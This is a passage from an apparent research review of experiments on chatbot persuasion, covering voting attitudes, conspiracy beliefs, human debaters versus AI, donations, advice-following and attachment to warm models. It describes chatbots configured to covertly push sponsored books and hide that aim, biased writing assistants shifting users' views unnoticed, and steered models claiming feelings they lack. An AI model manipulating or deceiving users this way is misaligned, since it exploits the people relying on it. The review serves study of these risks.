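Lin and colleagues tested the information account more directly than Hackenburg's team by forbidding some chatbots to use facts and evidence. In Canada, this cut the rise in support for Poilievre from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5, but it made no significant difference to vote choice for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Facts seem to help, but their effect on vote choice is less consistent than the information account would predict.

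The pro-Trump chatbot made less accurate statements than the pro-Harris one, although the gap narrowed as the conversations went on. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, regard such uneven accuracy as a danger in itself, because the researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful. Another AI model rated the statements' accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a set of news articles. But it also penalised opinion, giving 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity, largely because they were one-sided. The scores therefore measure slant as well as error.

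### Newer models and real campaign advertisements

In a Yale paper from March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots directly with the advertisements that campaigns already use, which neither of the two projects above did. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

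In the first experiment, some participants watched a 43-second video in favour of letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots also had a larger effect on the minimum wage, at 13.6 points compared with 5.9 for the advertisement. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

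In the same team's earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than human videos. The 2026 paper attributes the change to more capable models, which may be right, but the instructions also changed. The 2025 chatbots followed guidance, adapted from canvassing research, to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability. This resembles the deep-canvassing strategy that had done poorly in Britain. The newer chatbots were told either simply to persuade or to use information, and they typically wrote more than twice as many words. Running the old models with the new instructions would show how much of the improvement came from the models.

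Claude models had the largest effects in both experiments, and Grok 4 generally had the smallest. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused a net 16.7% of participants to switch between support and opposition on the minimum wage, compared with 10.7% for Grok 4.

Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in Britain. It appeared to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Across 4,790 conversations, citing sources or numbers was not associated with changes of opinion. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. But a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds, so this doesn't show that the suggestion persuaded them.

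The studies' results may differ because recent models supply plenty of facts without being told to, and an instruction to supply more crowds out other effective ways of persuading. The 2025 findings would then hold for the models of that time. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Beliefs about what is true

Unlike policy questions, questions about conspiracy theories often have a correct answer. The 2024 study that reported a fall of about 20% in conspiracy beliefs involved 2,190 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo replied to that evidence over three rounds. The control group talked with the model about something unrelated. The 20% is relative to the starting level of belief, so a person who began at 80 out of 100 would typically end at about 64. Most participants still leaned towards the theory afterwards,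 though with less confidence.

Thomas Costello, who led the study, and his co-authors Gordon Pennycook and David Rand later tested several versions of the conversation. They concluded in *Just the facts* (2025) that factual counterevidence caused the effect. This finding supports the information account more strongly than the political experiments do, perhaps because claims about particular events are easier to contradict with evidence.

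The method can only work on people willing to talk to a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who were led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive when it challenged their misconceptions, and were less willing to repeat the exercise. People who most distrust official accounts may be the least likely to accept a correction from a technology company's product, and are probably also the least likely to sign up for a study.

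### When the user does the writing

A language model can also influence people who haven't asked it about the topic. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had configured to favour one side. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted towards it.

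People might well accept a convenient phrase that they don't quite believe. The shift in the survey is more interesting because participants answered it without the assistant. They may have come to believe what they had just written, or the suggestions may have made one side's arguments come to mind more easily.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on issues including the death penalty. Biased suggestions shifted attitudes more when they appeared during writing than when participants read similar suggestions as ordinary text, so the arguments alone don't fully explain the effect. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not remove the effect.

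In these experiments, people went to the assistant for help with a task, as millions do at work, and it influenced them while helping. This doesn't quite match the usual picture of persuasion, because nobody had to agree to a debate.

### How long the changes last

Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes. When researchers followed up with participants, political effects had shrunk but not disappeared. In the British project, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Rand's manuscript *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* became the *Nature* paper on elections. In the published reviews of the manuscript, a referee summarized it as finding that about a third of the effect lasted for more than a month.

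The 2025 Yale study followed people for five weeks. Over that time, its chatbots' effect on attitudes to immigration fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, so 57% remained. The effect on the share of people who supported in-state tuition fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than half remained. How durable the effect appears therefore depends on which measure is reported. The human video's effect faded at almost exactly the same rate as the chatbots', which suggests that the fading has little to do with AI.

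Conspiracy beliefs are the exception, since Costello's team found the reduction essentially intact after two months. Changes in political opinion may fade faster because people keep hearing from the other side, whereas few are likely to hear new arguments for a particular conspiracy theory every week. The studies differ in too many other ways to test this guess. The 2026 Yale experiments had no follow-up, so it isn't known whether the newer models' larger effects last any longer. All of these follow-ups came after only one or two conversations, so they don't measure the effect of daily use, which might gradually shift someone's beliefs in one direction even if they forget each argument.

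### Would anyone listen?

A serious objection to drawing conclusions about elections from these experiments is that participants are paid to take part, whereas a voter at home can close the chat window, and most would never open it. Political scientists, following John Zaller, divide persuasion into two steps: a person must receive a message before they can accept it. Nearly every chatbot experiment measures only acceptance. Participants in the *Nature* experiments continued the conversation even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

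The objection matters more for chatbots than for other media, because a conversation needs people's cooperation, whereas an advertisement can interrupt a programme they want to watch. The conversations that worked best in Britain were long and full of claims, and people with little interest in politics seem least likely to sustain that kind. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point and call it perhaps the most important limit on their findings.

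A rough calculation shows how much exposure matters:

change across the electorate ≈ share of people who take part × average effect on them

In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations had the lasting 5-point effect from the survey experiment, the average change among everyone who saw an advertisement would be about 0.04 percentage points.

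The paper estimates that scaling this up to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes. That would be negligible nationally, but a campaign could in principle concentrate its spending on a close state.

### The price of a persuaded voter

The first reply to the objection is that campaigns already pay for exposure, so the relevant comparison is cost. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that offered no payment and got 55 conversations. With the cost of running the model, each came to $3.68. If 5 in every 100 conversations produce a lasting change of opinion, the cost per persuaded voter is

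$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

With the $1 payment, the cost was $53, and recruiting through Prolific lowered it to $48. They estimated $100 for a conventional video advertisement on YouTube. Chatbots therefore look cheaper but harder to expand, because Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, while a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people.

The comparison depends heavily on how much each effect is assumed to shrink outside the survey. People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the paper uses the lowest, 1%, and makes no reduction for the chatbots. With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots kept only half of their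 effect outside the survey, the $74 would become almost $150. Some reduction seems likely, because people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did.

It is reasonable to discount the chatbots less than the advertisement, because someone who types a reply has at least read the message. The range of $48 to $74 is still best read as an example of how to do the calculation. It also counts a changed opinion about college fees as a vote, although the change may never affect how someone votes.

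### An audience that is already there

An influential chatbot might not need to recruit anyone, because many people already use chatbots. The 2025 paper cites an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March of that year. If some of these people ask about an election, whoever controls the model or its hidden instructions could reach them without buying advertisements. In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that malicious actors could take control of AI systems that people trust for political advice.

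Neither the cost calculation nor most of the experiments apply to this case. A chatbot that argues openly for one candidate is easy to recognise, and the company behind it would probably lose users and attract press coverage. A slight slant in ordinary answers would be harder to detect. The writing-assistant experiments come closest to testing such a slant, and they suggest that people's views can shift without their noticing. They don't show how large the effect would be among people who also read the news, talk to their families and ask other chatbots.

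Evidence from real campaigns could narrow the range, but the 2026 US midterms are not until 3 November, so researchers can't yet use their results to study how chatbots affected the vote. Campaigns are already using AI, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compares chatbots with skilled human persuaders, cites a July 2026 NPR report on campaigns' use of AI and text-message bots and a Convos case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Text messages solve part of the exposure problem because they arrive on phones that people already check. But the people who answer a campaign's bot may be mostly its supporters, so a high reply rate would be weak evidence of persuasion unless the campaign had also chosen at random whom to text.

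## Experiments against human persuaders and on real choices

A campaign or charity considering a chatbot could hire people instead. The political experiments mostly compared chatbots with a neutral conversation or an advertisement, and they measured answers to survey questions. They don't show whether a chatbot persuades better than a skilled person, or whether the people it persuades change their behavior.

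### Debaters and canvassers against chatbots

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) addressed the first question in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, using four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They published the paper in June and revised it on 9 November under a more cautious title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten statements about British policy, such as that the country should keep the monarchy, from 0 to 100. A website then randomly connected each participant to a human persuader, a persuasive chatbot or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person. They exchanged messages for up to ten turns, usually over about 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the statement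 again. The persuasive chatbots ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and the researchers told them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier British project.

The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Their effect (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) |
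|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited through Prolific | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's expert opponents were tournament winners, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four elimination rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performer in each group won £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, depending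 on how their results compared with the AI's.

Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI. The best person's estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The estimation method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which is sensible when most people held no more than a few dozen conversations. Without this adjustment, a few people scored above the AI, but fewer than expected by chance.

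The AI led on all ten issues. Its lead was larger among participants who began by disagreeing with the statement (8.7 points) than among those who already leaned towards it (3.7 points).

The rules may have favoured the AI a little. Nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a professional canvassing by text message would normally have stock answers to paste in.

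### Why the experts lost

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in it. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and their conversations contained 54% more checkable claims. Their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI's effect on opinion was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

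The researchers also tried handicapping the AI. In the first experiment, debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The handicapped AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 51 words. Models tend not to follow exact word limits, so the researchers changed the requested length every day until the AI's average was close to the debaters'.

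Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is good evidence of a tie, because the interval excludes a 2-point lead for either side.

The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come from how much and how fast it can write, and much less from arguing better sentence by sentence. Random assignment makes this a strong inference, but the handicap changed length and delay together, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

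Hackenburg's team thinks that facts explain most of the difference. The handicapped AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without the handicap. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, and these two ratings fell more than those for enjoyment or feeling understood. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

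The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 extra claims, so they still made fewer than five per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made twelve. They may have chosen better facts, or been better at something that a count of claims doesn't capture. Long, detailed replies may also persuade by making a source look more expert, as the testimony account predicts.

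The result applies only to text. Text gives an advantage to a program that can produce 300 words in under a second, because speaking them would take about two minutes. Human persuaders may also benefit from their voice and face, or from already knowing the listener. The researchers also cite evidence to the contrary, including a study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. Repeating the experiment with speech would be more informative than further argument.

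In September 2026, the researchers surveyed the participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those with the canvassers. The effects had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader was an AI or a person. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

### An average of zero

Earlier comparisons were much less favourable to AI. Francesco Salvi and colleagues published one of the best known in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, they randomly assigned people to debate online against another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received basic personal information about the participant, such as age, sex, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had this information, but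 its lead was not statistically significant when it didn't. The much larger British project later found that personal information made little difference, so the apparent effect of personalisation in this study may have been partly due to chance.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the results of this study and six others to estimate the average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The seven studies included 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d, so AI and people were about equally persuasive.

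The results varied a lot around the average, and about three-quarters of that variation was beyond what chance would be expected to produce. In one study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at getting people to follow its suggestions in a quiz, but in others humans did as well or better.

Several features of the older studies help to explain why they found no overall advantage. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 tested a single written message, which gives a chatbot no chance to answer objections. Almost half the participants came from the 2025 Yale study, which compared chatbots with campaign videos rather than with people in conversation.

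Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format and the topic explained the differences. None of these was statistically significant alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. That figure deserves little weight, because a statistical model with several factors can fit only 12 results well by chance. In the blog post *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the newest studies favour AI because they put frontier models into live conversation. The results from the handicapped AI support this explanation. If the advantage comes from writing a lot quickly over several turns, an experiment that limits the AI to one short message removes most of it.

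### Petitions and donations

People can agree with a cause and do nothing about it. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign a real petition. Their two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

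A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The control group talked about something unrelated, so these figures include any effect of simply describing the cause. Participants in the first experiment could also donate part of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and the conversation raised the average donation by only 8p.

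Different instructions worked best for changing opinions and for getting people to sign petitions. Telling the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it raised signing the least of eight strategies, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the chatbot combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by asking people to plan when and how they would act, at 21.2 points.

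Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the effect on support was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (0.05). The researchers conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. They may be right, but 15 versions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Also, all eight strategies in the second experiment increased signing by similar amounts, which left little variation to explain.

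A more convincing clue is that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A chatbot that changes few minds could therefore still help a campaign by getting its existing supporters to act.

The contest with human persuaders ended with a test of this kind, in which 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, whose canvassing team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves, because such facts had done better than general information about an issue at getting people to act. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

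In the June version of the paper, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 17.2p over the control group, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 6.4p, making the AI nearly three times as effective. In the November version, the researchers report gains of about 21p and 7p and describe the AI as more than three times as effective.

The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' gain had an interval from 0 to 12.8p in the June analysis, and a small change in that gain would change the ratio a great deal. The difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, at 10.8p with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

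These sums are useful only for comparing the two sides. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23, and no charity would pay that to raise a few pence. Participants could give at most £1, so the experiment doesn't show which side would be better at securing large or monthly gifts. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

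Participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk. Tadepalli cites one campaign that used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterms, in which 1.7% of the people targeted replied. He concludes that success in studies does not carry over to real campaigns. The low reply rate confirms that getting people to engage is a problem, but it doesn't show how much the chatbots persuaded those who replied.

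### Books that someone paid to promote

Shopping suits chatbots better than canvassing does because shoppers start the conversation themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read ebooks to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

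The experiment had five conditions. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
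| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone who picked at random would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books. Instructing the chatbot to persuade them raised that rate by 34 percentage points, and the effect did not differ significantly between the five models.

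This is far larger than any effect on votes. One likely reason is that a reader who wants a thriller would be happy with any of dozens, so a little enthusiasm from the chatbot can determine which one they choose, whereas few voters are that indifferent between presidential candidates.

Only 22.3% of people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% of those who talked with the one that concealed its aim did. Those who noticed usually identified the sponsored books correctly. The chatbot that concealed its aim sold far fewer books for the imaginary sponsor than the open one did.

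The warning and labels lowered the share of participants choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply an interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the warning and labels may have helped somewhat or not at all. Even with them, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book.

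Participants could swap their book for $1, which gives some indication of whether these shoppers were worse off. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created real interest in the books. But most people in every condition preferred the dollar, so few of them may have cared much about what they had chosen. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions but barely changed among those who had used the search engine.

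The experiment picked the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as the rest on average, and participants who followed the chatbot's advice lost little. A shop's customers might lose more, because a retailer has reason to promote whatever earns it the most money. The experiment shows how easily a chatbot can redirect a purchase, but the harm to the customer depends on which product it promotes.

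### Taking a chatbot's advice

People also ask chatbots for advice about their health, jobs and relationships, where a bad choice matters more than it does with a novel. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such advice on 2,302 people in the UK. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants chose one of the three subjects and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests with the same model. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of all participants answered questions about what they had done since.

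Of the participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, whose conversations also contained some suggestions, 59.5% said they had done so.

Neither figure, nor the 16-point gap between them, shows how much the chatbot changed what people did. The answers were self-reported, and someone who was already planning to see a doctor could truthfully say she had followed advice to see one. The gap compares advice on personal problems with advice on hobbies. A better test would give people with the same problem either a conversation about it or no conversation, and compare what they did.

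Even among participants who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Participants were not clearly more or less likely to follow advice that was easy to reverse or had large consequences. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

A second model, trained on ratings by clinicians, careers coaches and counsellors, checked every reply and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. Without this filter, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial therefore shows that people tend to follow reasonable advice, but not whether they would follow bad advice as readily. They may be less likely to, since people in a 2026 study by Landes and colleagues rarely adopted moral advice from an AI when it came with poor reasons.

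Following the advice did not make participants measurably better off than the control group. Those who discussed a problem reported lower well-being at first, perhaps because problems such as a failing relationship are less pleasant to think about than topics such as gardening, but the groups did not differ by the follow-up. The paper's title goes slightly further than this finding. Everyone in the trial talked with a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. It is evidence against the advice itself having a special benefit after one session. Luettgau and colleagues also found that participants whose chatbot had their personal details reported higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not.

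Single-session experiments also don't reflect how people use a chatbot they rely on. In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had no memory of earlier sessions, a second received summaries of them, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. During a pilot, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

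Over the five days, participants' views of the model's competence and usefulness changed mostly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation affected how much they disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't establish whether chatbot use caused the changes that all three groups shared. The trial was designed to detect effects of about d = 0.3. In the British trial, the increase in advice-following from personal details was about a third of that size, which this trial could easily miss.

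The researchers also report that asking the AI for advice can influence how willing people say they are to ask other people. A trial that records only whether users follow the chatbot's advice would miss this effect, even though losing the habit of asking a friend could matter more to someone than any single suggestion.

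## Experiments on mood, attachment and agreeable chatbots

A nine-minute conversation can change an opinion, but attachment usually takes longer to form. To study attachment, researchers have to keep people talking to a chatbot for weeks, which is expensive, and few teams have done it. Their results depend heavily on what the comparison group was doing.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

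The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation, making nine groups. One version used only text. The other two spoke, and the researchers instructed one to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and the other "delightful, spirited, and captivating". Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

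Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 (39%) completed the trial, although it paid $100. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task three days in a row or hardly used the chatbot. Every group still had at least 99 people at the end, but dropout can undo the balance that random assignment creates. For example, if lonely people disliked the formal voice and dropped out, the people who kept using it would be less lonely on average even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness.

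### What the four scales measure

The trial had four main outcomes, each an average of answers to several questions.

| Outcome | Scale | Example of a question or statement | Average when first measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | "I lack companionship" | 2.22 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | How many friends could you call on for help? | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 1.45 |
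| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" | 1.20 |

The name of the second outcome is a little misleading. Participants answered six questions with a number of people, scored from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more). Only two questions were about how many people they had recently seen or heard from. The other four were about how many relatives and friends they could confide in or rely on. A lower score could therefore mean that someone felt close to fewer people, even if they saw just as many.

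The dependence questions come from a scale about dependence on other people, and some are extreme. One is whether participants feel "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot distances itself. Few people who are paid to chat for five minutes a day will agree with that, so most scores were near the bottom of the scale. The scale can detect severe dependence, but it could easily miss milder changes, such as a participant no longer phoning her sister. The researchers also didn't measure dependence and problematic use until participants had chatted for a week, so the baseline includes any change during that week.

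### Differences between the versions

After controlling for time spent using the chatbot, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. The largest difference was in emotional dependence, which was 0.11 points lower with the lively voice than with text. People given personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points less dependent.

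These differences are tiny on scales of three or four points, and they may not be real. The regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly what five weekly records per person would give. The analysis therefore seems to have counted each participant five times, which would make the results look more precise than they are. Fang and colleagues also ran a model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, and in that model none of the differences between versions or topics was statistically significant.

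Adjusting for time spent creates another problem, because the version affected how long people chatted. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the lively voice, so someone who chatted for six minutes a day was unusually keen if they used text but typical if they used the lively voice. Comparing the two could make text users look more dependent even if the version had no effect on dependence.

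Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month and so did socialising. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as possible causes.

### Why heavier use does not prove harm

The trial's most widely repeated finding is that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and scored lower on socialising. In OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) divided participants into ten groups by total time spent. Among the heaviest users, dependence and problematic use rose significantly, and socialising fell significantly.

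However, participants all had the same five-minute minimum and chose whether to continue, so those minutes were not randomly assigned. Daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

Suppose 1,000 participants all start with a loneliness score of 2.2. During the month, 100 of them go through a break-up, which would raise their score to 2.7 without a chatbot. They talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day and it comforts them, so their score rises only to 2.5. The other 900 chat for five minutes a day and stay at 2.2. The heavy users end the month 0.3 points lonelier than the light users, even though they are 0.2 points less lonely than they would have been without the chatbot.

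Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, doesn't help here because everyone started at the same level. The data would fit equally well if the effect ran the other way, with long chats replacing evenings with friends and making people lonelier. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random. In the abstract, Fang and colleagues accurately describe heavier use as "correlated" with worse outcomes, but in one heading they make the stronger claim that daily use "impacts" loneliness.

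### A warmer model, week by week

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The 2,028 British participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because 89% of them finished, dropout is much less of a worry.

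The researchers varied how much the model behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding more of the vector made the model warmer, so it joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences it could not have had and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five strengths, from coldest to warmest. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations.

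The warm models were at first 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. Participants had come to find the warm models slightly less engaging and the cold ones more so. They never rated the warm models as significantly more helpful.

The results for attachment were different. People with warm models felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, but they came to feel less understood by the model.

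Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. Ratings fluctuate from week to week, so some people would fit this pattern by chance, and the 23% is not a rate of dependency. The difference between the groups is more informative. About one more person fitted the pattern for every 23 who got a warm model instead of a cold one. The difference was one more person for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

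Engagement and attachment peaked with the moderately warm model and were lower with the warmest. The researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already slightly over halfway from neutral to that moderate level of warmth.

Participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory had almost no effect on how much they liked the model or on their wellbeing, and only small effects on a few measures of the relationship. If people become attached to chatbots because they feel known, as the relationship account suggests, memory should have had a larger effect. Warmth may make people feel known without memory, since participants rated warm models as more personalised even when the models remembered nothing.

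After a month with a warm model, people in the trial were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, even though nobody had argued about it. Most still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief.

### Comfort today, attachment next month

Kirk and colleagues found that people felt better straight after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. This advantage shrank over the month. Emotional health, a single score combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of warm and cold models. The interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05, which excludes even effects that psychologists would call small.

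Both groups used a chatbot for a month, so comparing them does not show whether a month of use makes a difference. The researchers recruited another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, and their emotional health at the end of the month was about the same as that of people who had discussed emotional topics every weekday. People who had discussed politics had slightly better emotional health than either group. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation study, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

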